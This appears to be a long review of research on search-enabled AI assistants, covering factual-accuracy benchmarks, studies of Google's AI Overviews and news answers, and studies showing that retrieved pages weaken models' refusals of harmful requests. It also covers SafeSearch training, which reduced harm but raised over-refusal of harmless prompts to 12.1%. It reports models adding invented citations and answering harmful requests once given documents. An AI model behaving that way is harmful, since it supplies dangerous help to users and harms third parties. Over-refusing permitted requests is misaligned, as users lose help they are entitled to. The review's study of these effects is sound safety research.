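Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, present a set of tests from Google that seems to offer the same comparison for many more models. FACTS Parametric asks questions that a model must answer from memory. FACTS Search gives every model the same search tool, Brave Search. FACTS Grounding supplies a document and tells the model to use nothing else. These are some of the scores:

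| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

The difference between Claude's 30.6% on Parametric and 73.2% on Search doesn't measure the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer from memory, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, an industrial chemical. For Search, they removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Many of the remaining questions take several steps to answer. One is to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

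Cheng and colleagues mention one direct comparison of answers with and without search. They made 932 of the search questions by replacing a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for "John Lennon". Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of these correctly with search off and 38% with search on. Current models are much better at searching, so the gain would probably be larger now.

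The Search scores also don't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of questions correctly, declined 4.4%, and got about 12% wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 73.2% correctly, declined 16.9%, and got about 10% wrong. By the earlier decision rule, Claude would be the better choice for someone who loses much more from a wrong answer than from no answer.

The Grounding column scores models that are given the right document, so they don't need to search for it. The document can run to 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. The best score was 74.2%. The judges checked each long response against both the document and the user's request, so some of the failures may be responses that didn't do what the user asked. But a model with a perfect search engine would evidently still make unsupported claims.

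### What the companies publish

AI companies release new models with a *system card*, a report on the model's tests and risks. Some system cards include rates of factual error, but usually only with search on or only with search off.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models, including GPT-5, released in August 2025, on real ChatGPT conversations. With browsing on for all four, 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5's thinking version were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The share of responses with at least one major error was 4.8% for GPT-5 and 22.0% for o3. Both models could look things up, so the difference came from how well they used what they found and what they already knew.

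Models make few errors on easier questions, so search has little to correct. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports rates from 0.6% to 5.7% for five models on three public tests of long factual answers. But Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have a rate of about 1% on one of those tests, LongFact, even without browsing. LongFact's topics are thoroughly documented on the web, so the models can answer most of its questions without searching.

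Anthropic has tended to test how well its models answer from memory. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which covers its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes three sets of factual questions, all asked without search. Anthropic again reports results on questions without search for the later Mythos 5.1, which gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5 because it abstained less often.

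The newest published hallucination rate is hard to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch post gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, and then 4.2% again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI doesn't always properly explain in the system card how it ran its evaluations. Even a stable rate wouldn't show what search contributes if it were measured only with search or only without it.

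### Three studies of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely read grounded answers. Three research teams checked them in 2026, and their estimates of the share of claims that are supported range from 57% to 89%.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April, and 7,583 of them returned an overview. A model from xAI split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of every page the overview cited. It found no support for 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

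The 11.0% is probably too high. The software couldn't read social media pages, and more than half of the claims it marked as missing or contradicted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would be about 5.3%. The temperature on a forecast page had also often changed by the time the software opened the page, so a correct overview looked wrong. This lowered the share of supported claims in the climate category to 48.2%.

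Oumi, an AI company, did its analysis for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. This let it check whether Google's overviews were right as well as whether their sources supported them. The Decoder reports that Oumi examined 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

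The overviews became more accurate, from about 85% correct to 91%, but harder to verify. The linked sources failed to support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2, and 56% with Gemini 3. The newer model may produce more answers from memory and rely less on the pages, or it may add more details around the answer. Oumi suggests a link to models that reason before answering, but it didn't test any of these explanations.

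In the second round, Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims. Oumi gave its judge model only the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to, not the rest of each page. Readers who open a link can see the whole page, so the method probably understates how well the citations support the claims. Oumi also makes the judge model and used the study to promote it, which is a reason for some caution.

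Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people actually search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about 3 points. This comparison addresses the errors, but not whether the questions resemble real searches.

Between 16 and 18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 harder questions, all about health, from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that includes doctors' criteria for a good answer. Their judge, an earlier model from Oumi, found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. Because it was stricter than people, they corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7% were supported, give or take about 11 or 12 percentage points.

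That figure leaves out factual statements without any citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements. Counting those as unsupported gives a measure close to citation recall, which comes to about 40% using Agnoli and colleagues' numbers.

### Why the estimates differ

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Short factual questions | Health questions, often long |
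| Text the judge compared | All pages the overview cited | Only the linked fragments | Pages cited for the statement |
| Claims with support | 89.0% | 67% | 56.7% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 41.9% | 39% (and also correct) | – |

The last two rows show how much depends on the unit. Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, but the average overview contained about 13 claims, so most overviews had at least one without support. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, only about 22% of overviews would have passed completely:

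$$0.89^{13} \approx 0.22$$

The actual figure was 41.9%, because the failures clustered in some overviews. This is close to Oumi's 39%, which also required the answer to be correct. "One claim in nine" and "more than half of all overviews" both describe Xu and colleagues' data.

The gap on health questions is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues found that health was the best category, with 94.8% of claims supported, though it included only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their own questions were more complex and that they used a different judge. Complexity alone can't account for the gap, because in their data the judge's support rate fell only from 52.2% on the simplest questions to 46.3% on the most complex.

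The matching rule may matter more. Suppose an overview cites eight pages, and Google links a statement to the second page when it is the sixth that supports it. Xu and colleagues' judge would accept the statement because one of the overview's sources contains the fact, while Agnoli and colleagues' would reject it because a reader who clicks the link won't find the fact there. Both rules are reasonable, but nobody has run them on the same overviews, so their effect on these figures is a guess.

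### Whether better support means better answers

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score each overview against the doctors' criteria. They found essentially no correlation (0.01) between that score and the share of supported statements. Overviews without any sources scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with sources scored 39.2%.

They offer three explanations. The pages may be outdated or may not reflect medical consensus, Gemini may answer mainly from its weights, or it may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. In the last case, the citations wouldn't show where the answer came from. Choosing among these explanations would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval, which they didn't do.

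Their scoring also made a relationship hard to find. The doctors' criteria often listed things that a good answer should include, and 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content. An overview's sources can support every sentence in it even when it leaves out the symptom that should send someone to hospital. The judge agreed with human coders on 81% of statements, and its errors would make any real correlation appear weaker still. They did find a slight positive correlation of 0.06 on shorter questions.

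Still, the result fits Oumi's, in which answers became more accurate but their sources supported them less often. Both results suggest that links are a poor guide to whether an answer is true unless someone opens them.

### News answers

Models are fairly good at checking whether sources support a claim, but news answers can fail in ways that it takes a journalist to notice. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which extended earlier work by the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

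The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The share rises to 81% when minor problems are included, according to ASIS International. Sourcing was the most common cause of the significant problems, at 31%, according to the EBU and BBC. Sourcing problems include attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* puts the share of answers with major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, at 20%.

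Gemini raised these averages considerably, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers and a significant sourcing problem in 72%. Each of the other three assistants had significant sourcing problems in less than 25% of its answers. If all four gave about the same number of answers, those three averaged roughly 35% for significant problems of any kind and 17% for significant sourcing problems.

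The 45% can't be compared with the 11% for AI Overviews because it counts whole answers, including those that journalists marked for faults other than unsupported claims, such as opinion or satire presented as fact. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since assistants use their reporting and compete for their audience. That doesn't make the journalists wrong, but another group might have set a different threshold for "significant".

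In a narrower test in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. This shows that the tools of early 2025 were bad at tracing a passage to its source, which is a different task from supporting a claim with a page they have already retrieved.

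Like the three overview studies, these news tests lack a human baseline. A fair comparison would be to give a reporter or a doctor the same question and the same pages, and have the same judge check the answer. People also misread and overstate sources, so a judge that rejects a third of an assistant's sentences might reject many of a person's too.

In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the later study was 37%. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, EBU members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

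## How retrieved text affects refusals of harmful requests

A retrieved page can support an answer that the assistant should never give, such as the home address of a nurse the user has been threatening. Models learn to refuse by training on harmful requests, but developers have designed this training mainly for requests without documents. Between April 2025 and September 2026, four research teams tested whether models still refuse when the input includes retrieved text. All four found models that refused less reliably, but the teams disagree about the cause.

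### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, in 16 categories including malware, disinformation and unauthorised legal advice. Each model answered each question twice, once without documents and once with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which a search program chose by the words they shared with the question. When paragraphs were supplied, the instructions limited the model to those paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, then judged the responses. This gave a *harmful response rate*, the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe.

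Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% of the time with them. Its unsafe answers fell in 7 of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. The rate changed markedly for eight of the eleven models. Letting a model use its own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

Wikipedia describes plenty of dangerous things, so the paragraphs themselves might seem to be the problem. An and colleagues had two models check them and found no harmful answer in 94.7% of the sets of five. Most of the others were about malware. This table shows harmful response rates for five of the eleven models, with the results split by whether the check found harmful material:

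| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were too rare to explain the overall rise. For Llama-3-8B, the total breaks down as

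$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%$$

About 82% of its unsafe answers therefore came with documents that the check had passed as safe. In a sample of such answers, An and colleagues saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, one model used an article on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from memory, despite being told to use only the documents.

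Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by retrieval, mainly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, usually on the grounds that the answer wasn't there. No other model refused more than 4.7%. A model that can't find harmless answers will often miss harmful ones too, and a safety test will count those failures as safe responses.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little, so the effect isn't inevitable. The size of the effect also depends on what counts as harm. A summary of an encyclopedia article on contract law might count as unauthorised legal advice, although most readers would see nothing wrong with it. All eleven models are from 2024 or earlier.

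### Agents that choose their own searches

Attaching five paragraphs to every question is a fairly crude form of retrieval. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) instead built and tested three search agents, one that searched Wikipedia and two that searched the open web. They ran each agent on five small models: four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

Search improved the answers. On factual questions about Wikipedia topics, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 2.15 out of 5 without search and 2.95 with it. On questions about web pages, it scored 3.30 without search, 3.59 with one web agent and 3.68 with the other.

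Meanwhile, the models refused fewer harmful requests. The table gives average refusal rates on two sets of such requests, XSTest and SafeArena, calculated from the published rates for each model and agent:

| | XSTest | SafeArena |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 97% | 84% |
| Search | 80% | 61% |
| Search with safety prompts | 86% | 73% |

A model that doesn't refuse can still give a harmless response, such as general advice on staying within the law. But the responses also became more harmful, with the average safety score falling from 4.91 to 4.57 on XSTest and from 4.54 to 3.86 on SafeArena, on a scale where 5 is safest.

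The *safety prompts* in the last row told an agent to consider ethical and legal problems before it wrote a query and to check its answer before giving it. With these prompts, refusals rose in 24 of the 30 combinations of model, agent and test set, and on average a little under half of the loss was restored. Only the Llama model with one of the web agents on SafeArena recovered completely, from 61% back to 82%. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia search on XSTest, refusals fell further, from 85% to 76%. Yu and colleagues conclude that such prompts fail to prevent the loss of safety, which is true if the standard is a full return to the refusal rate without search, but it overlooks the partial recovery.

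The paper's claim that safety declines as an agent gains access to more of the web also needs qualifying. Averaged over both sets of harmful requests, the Wikipedia agent refused 71% and the web agents 69% and 72%, so nearly all of the drop came from having search at all. The paper also claims that agents built on safety-trained models often behave worse than "uncensored" models (versions altered to stop them refusing) without search. That holds for some of the study's questions about social bias, but on the harmful requests every agent refused at least as often as the uncensored version of its model.

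Yu and colleagues also varied how much the Llama agent retrieved and how well it searched. A single document caused most of the drop in refusals, and retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds of searching reduced refusals only slightly further. Better queries, which found far more of the relevant documents on a separate test, did not make the agent less safe. On 250 harmless prompts, search made no significant difference to the agent's safety score. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text changes the model's behaviour. But their agents were also instructed to search, read and answer, while the plain models were not, so the instructions may have caused the change instead.

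### Pages that warn against the request

Retrieved text might weaken refusals even when it argues against the harmful act. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages. GPT-4 rated each page for relevance to the request and for stance, from opposing the act to supplying exactly what the request asked for. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then responded after fetching a page whose address was in the request, so they couldn't choose different pages. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

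| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| An unrelated page | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposes the act | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that partly supplies what was asked | 2.71 |
| A relevant page that supplies it in full | 2.91 |

The opposing pages included safety warnings and fact checks. One request was for an encyclopedia passage presenting war propaganda as fact. Llama-3.1-8B refused when it had no page, but it wrote the passage when given a fact-checking article that debunked the claim, and it added citations that weren't in the article.

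Nawal and colleagues report the rise in average score from 1.80 to 2.25 as 25%, which is easy to misread as 25% more harmful answers. The percentage also depends on the scale starting at 1. If a full refusal scored 0, the same responses would average 0.80 and 1.25, a rise of 56%. It is better to describe the change as a rise of 0.45 points on a five-point scale.

Even that figure is doubtful. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's rise, but for the four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the reported rise lies outside its own interval. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, has a reported rise of 0.70 and an interval of 0.14 to 0.59. The midpoints of all eight intervals average about 0.26, so the true effect may be little more than half the headline figure. The intervals show a reliable effect in five of the eight models.

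The Qwen models also account for much of the average increase. Their scores rose by an average of 0.70 points with an opposing page, compared with 0.20 for the other four models. Gemma-3-12B's score fell slightly.

Six larger models offered as online services showed smaller effects, mostly because they already refused nearly everything. An opposing page raised the score by 0.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two versions of Gemini Flash. These figures leave out requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which the averages for the open models include. On those requests, an opposing page made four of the six models much safer. Nawal and colleagues excluded them because such pages tend to discuss copyright enforcement instead of the work itself, and so aren't really on the same topic. That is a fair reason, but the copyright warnings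 still seem to have worked.

### Fetching and answering in one step

Nawal and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the fetch matters. In their main test, the model received the harmful request and the page's address together, then fetched the page and answered in one step. The average harm score over all relevant pages was 2.66. When the user first asked the model only to fetch the page and made the harmful request in the next message, the average was 2.44, and seven of the eight models scored lower. When the user pasted the page's text into the request, the average was 2.47.

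Their explanation is a *commitment bias*. A model that has already fetched a page for a harmful request has begun to carry it out, and is then less likely to stop. To check this, they tried some other arrangements on six of the models, using the pages that supplied what the request asked for:

- An ordinary greeting before the one-step request lowered the score by 0.10, compared with 0.29 for separating the steps. An extra message alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.
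- After the page was already in the conversation, one or two trivia questions before the harmful request lowered the score by only about another 0.1. The model doesn't seem to gradually forget the page.
- Fetching an unrelated page in the earlier message gave a score 0.92 lower than fetching the relevant one there. The topic of the page matters a good deal more than the timing.

They summarise the results in a simple equation:

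$$\text{rise in harm} = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma s$$

Here *B* is 1 if the model fetches and answers in one step and 0 otherwise. The page's stance, *s*, runs from 0 for a page that opposes the act to 1 for one that supplies what was asked. From the averages, β is 0.22 and γ is 0.66. An opposing page in the one-step version raised the score by 0.45, and subtracting β leaves about 0.23 for α, the effect of having any relevant page. These values describe the averages and don't show that the three effects are independent.

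Separating the steps removed only about a quarter of the total rise, and 2.44 is still well above 1.80. Among the larger models, the share of responses scoring 3 or more fell from 11.7% to 4.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but rose from 23.1% to 32.7% for DeepSeek-V3.

Fetching the page in a separate step did not make the models less useful. On 94 harmless trivia questions, seven of the open models averaged 68.5% correct in one step and 85.0% when they fetched the page first. But an assistant usually needs the request to determine what to fetch. If the user pastes a link, software could load it before giving the model the rest of the message, but searching for an answer requires the question.

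### When the page contains the answer

The documents in these studies differed in several ways at once. To separate the differences, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled which documents the models received in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They started with Wikipedia articles that contained potentially harmful information and had a Claude model write questions that those articles answered. They then gave 346 of the questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions: without documents, with the article that held the answer, with related articles that didn't hold it, and with random articles on harmless subjects.

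A response counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. For all five models, the harmful response rate was highest when the answer was in the input and lowest with random articles. With related articles, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as harmful as without documents, or less so. Phi-4 was slightly more harmful, though still very safe overall, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful.

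Indira Saravanan and Fraser give these rates only as a chart, but they list how often each model conveyed the specific harmful answer:

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
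| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These percentages measure accuracy and are higher than the harmful response rates. Some accurate answers only described historical events. Others gave the information with a note that it was for educational purposes, and the classifiers did not flag them.

The models were instructed to answer only from the documents, and when given random articles they often replied that the documents didn't contain the information. The low figures for random articles are therefore not evidence that the models had become more careful. A user who receives that reply might try again with a better search. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count these replies separately from safety refusals, and the replies became more common as the documents became less related to the topic. In one pair of responses, Phi-4's answer without documents included a warning that the request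 was dangerous and suggestions for where to find support, while its answer with random articles included only a statement that the articles were about gardening.

The classifiers agreed only moderately. Each flagged between 14% and 20% of all responses, and one almost never flagged fraud or financial crime. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a similar broad pattern with each classifier, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

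### Which explanation fits the results

*Harmful content in the pages* clearly matters. Responses were most harmful when the pages contained the answer, and harm scores rose as pages supplied more of what the request asked for. Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses four times as often with unsafe Wikipedia paragraphs as with safe ones. But this can't explain why, in three of the studies, some models became more harmful with pages that didn't contain a harmful answer.

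*The length of the input* is a poor explanation on its own. Safety training uses mostly short conversations, so a long input might take a model outside the conditions in which it learned to refuse. Yet unrelated pages also lengthen the input, and they did not raise harm. In the test by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the most harmful condition used a single article, while the others with documents usually used three. However, their random articles may have been shorter than the related ones, as they were in the example they print. Nawal and colleagues made a fairer comparison, measuring the probability that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would begin its reply with a refusal. It was 83% without a page, 18% with an opposing page and 77% with an unrelated page of the same length. Cutting relevant pages to 400-word summaries also left about two-thirds of the rise in harm. An and colleagues found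 that more paragraphs led to more unsafe answers, which fits the length explanation, but the cause could equally be that more paragraphs contain more useful material.

*Topical relevance* explains more. On this account, a page about a dangerous subject prompts the model to produce what it already knows about that subject, even if the page is a warning. When GPT-4o removed words about the topic from the opposing pages but kept their disapproving tone, the Qwen model's probability of refusing recovered from 18% to 65%. Its harmful answers were also closer to what it wrote with its refusals removed than to the text of the page.

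That evidence comes from only two models, both Qwen. The comparison with the models' own knowledge uses only 14 answers from one and 11 from the other. For the refusal test, Nawal and colleagues say they chose 50 requests per model on which an opposing page had already raised harm, but elsewhere they count only 26 and 28 such requests in the sample they drew from. Choosing requests this way would also make the drop in refusals look larger than it is for a typical request.

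Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results are the main evidence against relevance as a general cause, because related articles made only one of their five models, Qwen-2.5-7B, clearly more harmful. That model also showed one of the largest effects with opposing pages. Neither study found a reliable effect for Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B when a page opposed the act or merely shared its topic. So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They still conflict, though, because in Nawal and colleagues' test, pages that discussed the act without enabling it raised Gemma's and Llama's scores by about 0.4 points.

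Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers much more often when it was given safe paragraphs, but its successor showed no such rise with related articles. Differences between the two studies may explain this. An and colleagues selected paragraphs by the words they shared with each question, so some safe paragraphs may have held useful pieces of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a model to check that related articles did not answer the question. They also left out legal, medical and financial advice, where a plain summary can count as a violation.

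A change of task could explain why relevance matters. A model given only a request has to judge whether to fulfil it, but one that is also given documents and told to answer from them has a summary to write, and may treat the decision to answer as already made. An et al. and Yu et al. both suggest this. The partial success of safety prompts is consistent with this explanation, since they make judging the request part of the task again.

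This explanation is consistent with the finding that unrelated pages did not make the model more harmful, even though its task was the same. A model can't write the summary if the page has nothing to do with the request. Llama-3-8B showed a similar effect on harmless questions. When told to use only the documents, it answered 65.2% correctly with relevant paragraphs and 0.3% with random ones, although it must have been able to answer many of them without any documents. The random documents suppressed answers the model could otherwise have given, and this effect doesn't depend on whether the answers are harmful.

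The most plausible explanation is therefore that relevance and the change of task both matter. A relevant page gives the model a task it can complete, and the model fills any gaps from memory. None of the four studies tests this directly, because they always paired relevant pages with instructions to use them. A better test would leave a relevant page in the input and make the harmful request without mentioning it. If the model still refused less often, the page's topic alone would be enough to reduce refusals.

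This account also explains why Yu and colleagues found that safety hardly depended on what their agents retrieved. They varied the number of documents and the quality of the queries, but the agents always searched for things related to the request. Yu and colleagues never tested pages on an unrelated subject, where the other studies found the biggest difference.

### How far the results reach deployed assistants

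Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models behind the leading assistants. Size seems to help, but not reliably. Among the Qwen models, the benefit of separating fetching from answering shrank from 0.41 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 32 billion. The effect of opposing pages grew from 0.70 at 3 billion to 0.97 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.18 at 32 billion. In Yu and colleagues' tests of Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, the larger models were generally safer, but all of them became less safe as agents.

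The effect of retrieved documents on commercial models ranged from almost none to a clear increase in harmful responses. Based on the rates in this section's first table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall harmful response rate with documents was about 1%, and GPT-4o's was about 13%. Both models are old, and none of the four studies tested a commercial model released after mid-2025. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because sending them harmful questions would have broken the companies' terms of service. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but a low harmful response rate without documents is weak evidence of that. Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a rate of 0.3% without documents, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to it when documents were added.

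We also learn little from these studies about what happens when an assistant chooses its own pages on the open web. Nawal and colleagues gave eleven models harmful requests with an optional tool for opening web pages and recorded whether they used it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen used it for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. The researchers had instructed the models to consult the web, which probably raised these figures. They did not score the answers, so a model that opened a page may still have refused. The agents that Yu and colleagues built, however, did search for themselves, and the work on SafeSearch likewise found search agents more harmful than their base models.

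Deployed assistants may also have safeguards that these tests mostly left out, such as a separate filter that checks answers before the user receives them. When Nawal and colleagues added a filter, the share of responses scoring 3 or more fell from 46.4% to 5.1% with a relevant page and from 24.6% to 3.6% without a page. The filter removed most of the harm that retrieval added, but it also wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of responses with a page, compared with 7% to 9% without.

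Requests like the one for the nurse's address remain largely untested. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded questions about private information because they assumed that Wikipedia doesn't contain any. A model without search would be unlikely to know where a particular nurse lives, so it could do little harm even if it were willing to help. A web search could supply the address, and all five models they tested were most harmful when the text they were given contained the answer.

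## Ways to keep search both useful and safe

Most training for search agents rewards correct answers and ignores harm. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects an agent's behaviour and then tried to correct it.

One study tested several small open models on 1,732 harmful requests. Two of its three test sets, RRB and StrongREJECT, state the requests plainly. The third, WildTeaming, disguises them with role-play and similar tricks. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether each response was safe.

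According to the paper's summary, search agents gave harmful responses up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training for accuracy alone. On StrongREJECT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful responses 14.3% of the time without search and 27.3% of the time as a search agent. After Search-R1-style accuracy training, the rate was 36.3%.

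The effect varied a lot between models. With search, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 1.9% to 11.2% on StrongREJECT, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 8.8% to 7.9%. On WildTeaming, search made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model because the tricks already worked 82% of the time without it.

Accuracy training also made agents search more often on harmful requests. On the two plainly worded sets, harmful responses were most common after at least one unsafe query and least common when the agent didn't search. But the unsafe queries may not have caused the harmful responses, because a model that is already likely to help with a kidnapping will probably write unsafe queries as well as a harmful answer.

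### A reward for each query

SafeSearch trains an agent on 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 harmful requests, shuffled together. A correct answer to a factual question earns 1, and bad formatting costs 0.1. For a harmful request, the reward for a well-formatted response is

$$R = 0.5\left[F + 0.01\,(v_1 + 0.9\,v_2 + 0.81\,v_3)\right]$$

*F* is the score for the final response. It is −1.5 for an unsafe response and 1 to 4 for a safe one, depending on helpfulness, with a flat refusal getting 1. Each *v* is the score for one query, +1 if the query is safe and −3.5 if it isn't. The agent can make up to three queries, and unused ones add nothing.

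Suppose a user asks how to track a partner's phone in secret. In this invented run, the agent first searches for the law on covert tracking, which the judge labels safe, and then for apps that hide themselves from the phone's owner, which it labels unsafe. The final response explains the law and describes how two people can agree to share their locations. With a helpfulness of 3, the run scores

$$0.5\left[3 + 0.01\,(1 - 0.9 \times 3.5)\right] \approx 1.49$$

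With a safe second query, the run would have scored 1.51. If the agent had recommended the hidden apps, the run would have scored −0.76. The final response therefore affects the score far more than the queries do. The small query reward can still affect training because it applies at the query itself, so the agent gets feedback on that step as well as on the whole run.

The penalty also discourages the agent from searching when it is unsure whether a query is safe. A query's average score is positive only if its chance of being safe is above 3.5/4.5, or about 78%.

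### What SafeSearch achieved

This table compares the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent after accuracy training alone with the same agent after SafeSearch training:

| Test set | Harmful response rate | Harmful response rate, second judge | Responses that used search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRB | 32.4% → 2.2% | 34.5% → 7.2% | 72.8% → 21.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3% → 0.2% | 40.6% → 5.9% | 68.6% → 4.9% |
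| WildTeaming | 87.3% → 1.9% | 91.5% → 15.7% | 62.5% → 8.5% |

Harm, as scored by the main judge, fell by more than 90% on every set. Accuracy on three sets of factual questions stayed the same or rose by about two points.

However, GPT-OSS-20B also provided the training rewards, so the agent may have learned to take advantage of that model's errors. Scores from the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels more often (94.3% against 89.1%), showed reductions of 79% to 85%. By the same judge's scores, helpfulness stayed level on StrongREJECT and fell slightly on the other two sets.

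Zhan and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Removing only the query reward raised harmful response rates to between 3.6% and 8.9%. Also removing the helpfulness score left the agent about as safe as the full version, but its helpfulness dropped to between 1.4 and 1.8, close to flat refusal. A developer who only wants safety could use a much simpler reward. The query reward is useful mainly when the agent is also rewarded for helpfulness, which gives it a reason to search.

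SafeSearch also made the agent more cautious with harmless requests. The agent refused 12.1% of 300 prompts from *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of *over-refusal*, or declining a request that has a safe and plausible answer. The accuracy-trained agent refused 1.0%, and the untrained one 5.4%. Some of the SafeSearch agent's refusals still offered something useful. When one prompt asked for harmless compounds that look dangerous when mixed, for use in a YouTube video, the agent declined but offered safe alternatives.

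The method worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the WildTeaming requests. Zhan and colleagues did not test SafeSearch on models larger than 7 billion parameters, and every search used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. An agent on the open web would find more dangerous material, so it could perform worse.

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, retrained SafeSearch agents to compare with their own method and found smaller benefits. Averaged over the same three test sets, harm fell from 57.8% to 20.0% for the Qwen model, a 65% reduction. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 43.9% to 24.8%, still above the 19.1% for the plain Llama model without search. They used a different judge and had an interest in beating SafeSearch, but their results are a good reason not to expect a 90% cut elsewhere.

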